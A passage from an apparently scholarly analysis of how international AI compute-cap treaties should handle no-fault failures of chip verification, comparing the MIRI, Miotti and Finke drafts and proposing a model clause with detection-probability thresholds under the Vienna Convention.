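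## Defining no-fault verification failure in an AI agreement

Negotiators could avoid most of these legal arguments by defining no-fault verification failure in the treaty and agreeing in advance on its consequences. The leading draft AI treaties do not do this, although one comes close.

### What the published drafts provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. In the version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, Article XV copies the supreme-interests formula from the nuclear treaties and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During those months, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about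 $500,000 in 2025.

A parallel version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its withdrawal article is the same in substance, but an international agency receives the notice and supervises the handover. In the November report, a technical body does this together with an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Neither version requires the departing state to name the extraordinary events.

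Scher and colleagues wanted barriers to withdrawal because if one state left to race ahead, others could follow. Having to hand over its chips would deter almost any state from leaving on a pretext. But it would also make withdrawal nearly useless to State A, which would have to give up its own chips because it could no longer tell how State C was using its chips.

Article VII(3) of the November report is closer to what A needs. If the technical body judges that current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that hardware is free of prohibited activity, the host must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that it stays off. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes this as a duty to shut down a facility if nobody can verify its chips.

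This rule applies whether or not anyone is to blame, and it addresses A's actual worry. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power far more easily than they can confirm what it is computing. However, the rule doesn't quantify "sufficient assurance", set a deadline for repairs, or give the other parties a right to suspend or leave if the failure lasts. If A, B and C all use the same chips, one university paper could shut down most AI services in all three countries. According to MIRI, Executive Council members can also veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China might block a finding about its own data centres.

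The same draft restricts research that would undermine verification and bars parties from funding or publishing research that the technical body has banned. If the ban covered attacks on attestation and a university in State B published one, A could call the resulting failure B's violation. Such a ban would keep some attack methods from cheats, but it would also discourage the researchers most likely to find a latent flaw first.

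*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also copies the supreme-interests formula, requiring six months' notice and a statement of the events that prompted the withdrawal. The draft leaves inspection arrangements to later negotiation, so it contains no agreed measure whose failure it could define.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax a cap on training. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some naval treaties had clauses triggered by a specific event, but these only loosened limits or led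 to a conference.

Finke's conditions concern a cap that is no longer needed because AI has become safer. After a verification failure, the cap may be needed as much as ever, but A wants relief because it can no longer trust the others to observe the cap. Finke's fixed term would still help A a little. If attestation broke in the third year, A would have to wait at most three more years for the term to end, unless it agreed to an extension.

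| Draft | Notice to leave | Statement of events | What the departing state gives up | Rule on failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 6 months | Required | Nothing | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Not required | Large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Host switches off hardware that nobody can verify |
| Finke | 4 months | Not specified | Nothing | None |

### Silence, a ban or a clause

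Negotiators could leave no-fault verification failure out of the treaty. This takes no negotiating time and leaves the parties free to react to failures that nobody imagined. It also preserves the plea of changed circumstances, since a party opposing the plea would have less evidence that the parties foresaw the failure. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 without any clause on the subject.

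An agreement that doesn't address no-fault verification failure works badly once the parties disagree, because A then has only the exit clause and the general law, which it would struggle to use. The omission may also lead to retaliation against a state that has done nothing wrong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with added devices that can prove how their owners use them. One agreement it describes has no direct enforcement, but a state that fails to comply, or to prove that it is complying, must expect the others to retaliate, probably by ceasing to verify and comply themselves. An honest state with broken chips cannot prove its compliance, so it could face the same retaliation as a state that cheats.

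A second option is to bar parties from using a no-fault verification failure as a reason to suspend or leave the treaty. States can probably agree to this, since they are free to decide in advance who bears a risk. The ban would prevent an outsider from dissolving the treaty by breaking a chip, and would remove any reason for a party to hope that the chips break.

Whether A should accept a ban depends on why it wanted the cap. Suppose A would lose 40 units if C secretly gained a lead while A held back, and 20 units in an open race. If p is the chance that C cheats after the failure, A does better to stay under the cap when

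40p < 20

that is, when p is below 0.5. A government that fears a rival's military advantage might reason this way and want an exit in case p turned out to be higher. But MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. A government that agreed would put the loss from an open race at 40 as well, and it would gain nothing by leaving however likely C was to cheat.

Governments of the first kind may refuse to sign a treaty that contains a ban. The ban would also achieve little if the treaty kept an ordinary supreme-interests clause, because A could leave and give another reason.

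The third choice is an explicit clause that provides for repair first, then suspension, then withdrawal. A gets an intermediate remedy without accusing anyone. B gets time to repair the fault and some assurance that A cannot leave the next day. But the clause takes effort to negotiate, may not cover the failure that actually happens, and weakens the plea of changed circumstances. It still seems the best of the three for a cap that some parties accept mainly out of fear of their rivals.

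### What the clause has to settle

The clause first needs a list of the verification measures it covers. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, declarations of what the chips are doing, and reruns of declared work. The technical body in their proposal can change this list, which suits a fast-moving technology. But a failure clause needs a fixed list at any given time, so that everyone knows how much assurance they have lost. The list should also leave out each state's own intelligence, so that A cannot suspend the cap because one of its spy satellites broke down.

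The list should show which measures can fail together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts verification methods into layers, grouping those with similar tradeoffs and assumptions. Negotiators could use the same approach and record, for example, whether inspectors rely on attestation logs to choose their visits, since this determines whether the chance of detection after the university's paper is 0.70 or 0.55.

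Next, the clause must define a defect. The inspectorate or an independent laboratory should be able to reproduce the fault on a chip that the treaty covers, so that a rumour is not enough. The definition should include chips that still produce statements if those statements can be forged. It should also cover both latent flaws and breaks that occur later, so that A does not have to prove when the weakness arose.

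A defect matters only if it reduces the chance of detecting cheating, so the clause needs a way to measure that reduction. It should also exclude any party that sabotages the equipment, conceals a defect or refuses to repair it, while still protecting the other parties.

Often nobody will know what caused a verification failure, at least for the first few months. B controls most of the relevant records, so the sensible rule is to presume no fault as long as B hands them over. This avoids punishing B for being hacked, and the condition keeps B from benefiting if it destroys the evidence. If investigators later prove that B sabotaged verification, anything A did under the clause in the meantime remains lawful.

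The clause should also state that a no-fault failure is not a violation. Otherwise, the failure could put B, and perhaps all three states, in breach of any promise elsewhere in the treaty to "maintain functioning attestation."

The parties must then decide which obligations pause. The duty to exchange statements can stop immediately, because nobody gains from statements that can be forged. Pausing the cap is riskier because nobody can undo a training run. If the cap does pause, inspections and power monitoring should continue, so that B and C can at least see what A is training. A more cautious treaty could raise the cap to an interim limit instead of pausing it, as the naval powers did with battleships in 1938.

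Finke's method for choosing a notice period can also help set the length of the repair period. He chose four months by imagining a state outside the treaty that was building a data centre to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. But State C already has data centres, so the relevant time is how long a forbidden training run takes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which their draft prohibits training. At that rate, 1,600 H100s would need about a week.

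C could therefore finish a run of that size before A had drafted its notice, and no workable right of suspension would take effect soon enough to prevent it. Fast protection has to come from extra inspections or switching chips off. Suspension can wait until engineers have had a fair chance to repair the fault.

### A model clause

The following text is the author's illustration. It borrows ideas from the drafts above but comes from none of them.

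> **No-fault verification failure.** (1) A no-fault verification failure occurs when a reproducible defect in a listed measure, whenever it arose, lowers the annual probability of detecting a prohibited training run in the territory of a Party (the host) by at least 0.03, calculated under the Annex. (2) Such a failure is not a violation of this Treaty. But a Party that sabotages a listed measure, conceals a defect for more than seven days or refuses a required repair is at fault, violates an essential provision and may not use this Article. (3) If the cause is unknown, the Parties shall presume no fault unless the host withholds relevant records. (4) From the first report of the failure, Parties may stop exchanging the failed measure's output. All other obligations continue for at least 90 days. The host shall admit substitute inspections until it has repaired the measure. (5) If the probability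 is below 0.60 after those 90 days, any Party other than the host may suspend the training limit for itself on 30 days' notice, and the remaining Parties may then do the same. All other obligations continue. The limit applies again when the probability reaches 0.60. (6) If the probability is below 0.60 one year after the first report, any Party other than the host may withdraw on three months' notice. (7) A Party may suspend or leave this Treaty because of such a failure only under this Article.

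The Annex would give each layer an agreed value and explain how to combine them. With the values from the invented treaty, it would produce these results:

| What has failed | Annual chance of detection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | None |
| Inspection | 0.90 | Repair |
| Power and network monitoring | 0.88 | Repair |
| Monitoring and inspection | 0.80 | Repair |
| Attestation | 0.70 | Repair |
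| Attestation, when inspectors relied on its logs | 0.55 | Repair, then suspension |
| Attestation and inspection | 0.50 | Repair, then suspension |
| Attestation and monitoring | 0.40 | Repair, then suspension |

The 0.03 trigger covers the complete loss of any one layer, since the smallest such loss is 0.04. It should exclude a brief outage in one data centre.

The floor of 0.60 reflects a judgement about C's incentives, because it deters C only if C's gain from a successful secret run is at most one and a half times its loss if caught. If A believes that C would gain ten times what it would lose, the floor is much too low for A, because the treaty would allow only a repair at some detection levels that do not deter C. A would have to secure a higher floor during the negotiations.

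The table also shows a weakness in relying on the chance of detection alone. If monitoring and inspection both failed, that chance would still be 0.80, so nobody could suspend the cap. But the whole treaty would then depend on the chips' statements, and a flaw in those would reduce the chance of detection to zero. Negotiators might therefore add a rule that at least two layers must be working.

### The university's paper under the clause

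Suppose the paper appears on day 1, an independent laboratory reproduces the attack, and B reports the defect the same day. If inspectors choose their visits without using attestation logs, detection falls by 0.24 to 0.70. This is a no-fault verification failure, so all three states must repair their chips and admit substitute inspections. Because 0.70 is above the floor, A cannot suspend the cap on day 91 or leave after a year, even if replacing the chips takes that long. If B refuses a required repair, paragraph 2 applies.

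If inspectors did rely on the logs, the annual probability of detection falls to 0.55. A still has to wait 90 days and then give 30 days' notice, so the earliest it can suspend the cap is about day 121. This delay is a real drawback, because the chance of catching a run that C starts on day 1 is only about 0.23 by then.

However, B and C can probably prevent the suspension fairly cheaply. Power monitoring still works with probability 0.5, so to bring detection back to the floor, inspection needs to catch a forbidden run with probability 0.2:

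1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60

It now does so with probability 0.1. Roughly twice as many random visits might be enough. A would get the assurance it wanted, and the cap would stay in force. If the inspectorate cannot find enough inspectors and the figure is still 0.55 a year after the report, A may withdraw on three months' notice and keep its chips.

In the last case, engineers at a government laboratory in B reproduce the attack in March, but B does not report it until September. B is at fault under paragraph 2 from the eighth day of its silence. Even if detection never fell below 0.70, A could claim a material breach, because B violated a duty that the treaty describes as essential. Paragraph 7 does not prevent this, since A is relying on B's concealment and not on an innocent failure.

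### How the clause fits the Vienna Convention

Article 54(a), which Finke quotes, allows a party to withdraw "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty". Article 57(a) applies the same rule to suspension, whether for all the parties or for one of them. Paragraphs 5 and 6 of the model clause rest on these articles. A would need to prove only that the conditions in the clause were met, not that a change was fundamental or unforeseen, or that performance was impossible.

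The clause also has to say that only the training limit pauses, because a treaty right of suspension otherwise applies to the whole treaty. A careful drafter would add a sentence saying that the 30 days in paragraph 5 replace the three-month procedure in Article 65, to avoid a dispute over which applies. The Article 65 procedure is for parties that rely on the Convention's own grounds. B might argue that Article 57 is one of those grounds, and A would answer that its right comes from the AI treaty.

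Article 60(4), which preserves a treaty's own provisions on breach, matters only when a party is at fault. The model clause makes concealment a violation of an essential provision but does not set a special penalty for it. A would therefore have to use the ordinary rules on material breach, which normally require three months' notice and are hardly faster than the procedure for an innocent failure. The parties could add a right to suspend the cap 14 days after proof of concealment, and Article 60(4) would preserve that right.

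The clause would almost certainly defeat a plea of changed circumstances based on the same failure, because it proves that the parties foresaw that failure. Paragraph 7 also excludes the plea. A would find it similarly hard to claim error over a latent flaw, because the words "whenever it arose" show that the parties knew the chips might already have one.

A negotiator might try to keep the plea by adding that the clause leaves Article 62 unaffected. That would remove the exclusion in paragraph 7, but the parties would still have foreseen the event, and Article 62 covers only unforeseen changes. B could also cite a preamble like the one in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which recognises that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify compliance. If A wants protection against losing every layer at once, it should ask for a faster procedure in the clause itself.

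### If State A can still leave for its supreme interests

Most drafts would also give A a supreme-interests clause, which lets A decide for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal are met. Paragraph 7 still limits this right. If A gave notice of withdrawal and cited the broken chips as its reason, B could answer that A had agreed in the same treaty not to use an innocent failure as grounds for withdrawal. A's discretion to judge its own interests would be a weak reply, because paragraph 7 rules out only this reason and leaves A free to judge every other event.

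A could give another reason for withdrawing, such as a crisis with C. Under MIRI's withdrawal article it would not have to give any reason, so nobody could show that it had violated paragraph 7. Any clause of this kind should therefore come with Miotti's requirement of a written statement. A could still lie, but the other parties could compare its statement with what its officials had said about the chips.

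The notice period for withdrawal may restrain A more than paragraph 7 does. With three months' notice, as in the NPT, A could leave the treaty on about day 91, a month before the model clause would let it begin to suspend the cap, so an impatient government would choose to leave. Finke's four months would roughly match the model clause, while MIRI's twelve months and surrender of chips would make the model clause much more attractive to A. The general exit should take longer than the repair period and the notice of suspension combined, or few governments will bother with the repair.

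### Can the parties agree on a probability?

Critics could reasonably say that nobody knows the chance of catching a secret training run. The inspectorate could estimate it by staging mock runs without warning its inspectors. If they caught 11 out of 20, the best estimate would be 0.55, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.74, from well below the floor to well above it. Narrowing the interval to about 0.05 either side of the estimate would take nearly 400 mock runs.

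For this reason, the model clause uses values that the parties agree in advance and record in the Annex. After a failure, they would determine which layers had stopped working and look up the result there. Finke notes that easily verified conditions generally capture the underlying risk less accurately, and the Annex involves the same tradeoff. Its figures would be partly a convention, like the tonnage limits in the naval treaties, and the parties would need to revise them regularly.

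Some disputes would remain, and one of them could decide the outcome. Suppose the experts disagree about how much the inspectors relied on attestation logs. A's expert puts inspection's remaining chance of catching a run at 0.1, B's expert says 0.4 and a neutral expert says 0.25. If the Annex uses the middle figure, detection is

1 − (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.625

and the cap stays in force. The middle figure has an advantage over the average because B's expert cannot change it by claiming 0.9 instead of 0.4. But the neutral expert then has great influence, so the parties would have to choose that person before any failure.

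The alternative is to let a technical body decide whether assurance is "sufficient", as Scher and colleagues do. This avoids false precision and may be easier to negotiate, but it delays the dispute until a crisis, when each government knows which answer it wants. Agreed figures seem better for deciding when a party may suspend the cap, though a technical judgement may be good enough for ordering repairs.

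### Would the clause invite pretexts?

A party that wants to leave the agreement might welcome a broken chip, or even arrange for one. A could discover a flaw, keep it secret for two years and disclose it when its companies were ready to exceed the cap. Paragraph 2 treats that as concealment, so A could not use the clause. Concealment would be hard to prove, however, because A could pass its discovery to a friendly university and appear to learn of the flaw when everyone else did.

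Private companies also have a motive. Finke expects firms with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever the condition's purpose. These firms might pay researchers to break attestation. Finding a flaw is useful even if the sponsor has bad motives, because the flaw already exists and a cheat might find it next. Sabotaging sound chips has no such benefit. The law of state responsibility would not normally attribute a company's sabotage to A, so the clause should bar A from benefiting from sabotage by companies under its jurisdiction.

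The model clause limits how far A could use it as a pretext. A cannot choose the figures, it must wait at least 120 days, and B and C can often defeat the claim by admitting more inspectors. A government looking for an excuse would find it easier to use the supreme-interests clause, which requires only a decision and a notice. The objection is stronger against a treaty with no general right to withdraw, where the failure clause might be the only way to leave.

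### Who will still maintain the equipment?

If an innocent failure is not a violation, B may spend less on preventing one. Suppose proper maintenance costs B 3 units a year and lowers the annual chance of a failure from 10 to 4 per cent. Maintenance then pays for itself only if a failure would cost B more than

3 / 0.06 = 50 units

Under the model clause, B still has to repair the chips, admit extra inspectors and risk A suspending the cap. If these burdens total less than 50 units, B has a selfish reason to neglect its equipment. Negotiators could add to them by adopting MIRI's rule that hosts must switch off hardware that nobody can verify.

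Raising the cost of a failure also makes it more tempting to hide one. If an honest report would cost B 60 units, and B sees a 30 per cent chance that the others would discover its silence, B will report only if being caught would cost it more than

60 / 0.3 = 200 units

A treaty that imposes severe consequences on the host when verification fails needs a much heavier penalty for concealment or a much better chance of detecting it.

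A separate maintenance duty would reduce this problem. The treaty could require B to install security updates within 30 days and keep records of each meter's calibration. Inspectors could check both before anything failed, and B would be in violation if it skipped the work, even if every chip was sound. This duty should not go into paragraph 2, because every act listed there counts as a violation of an essential provision, and one late update should not allow A to suspend the cap.
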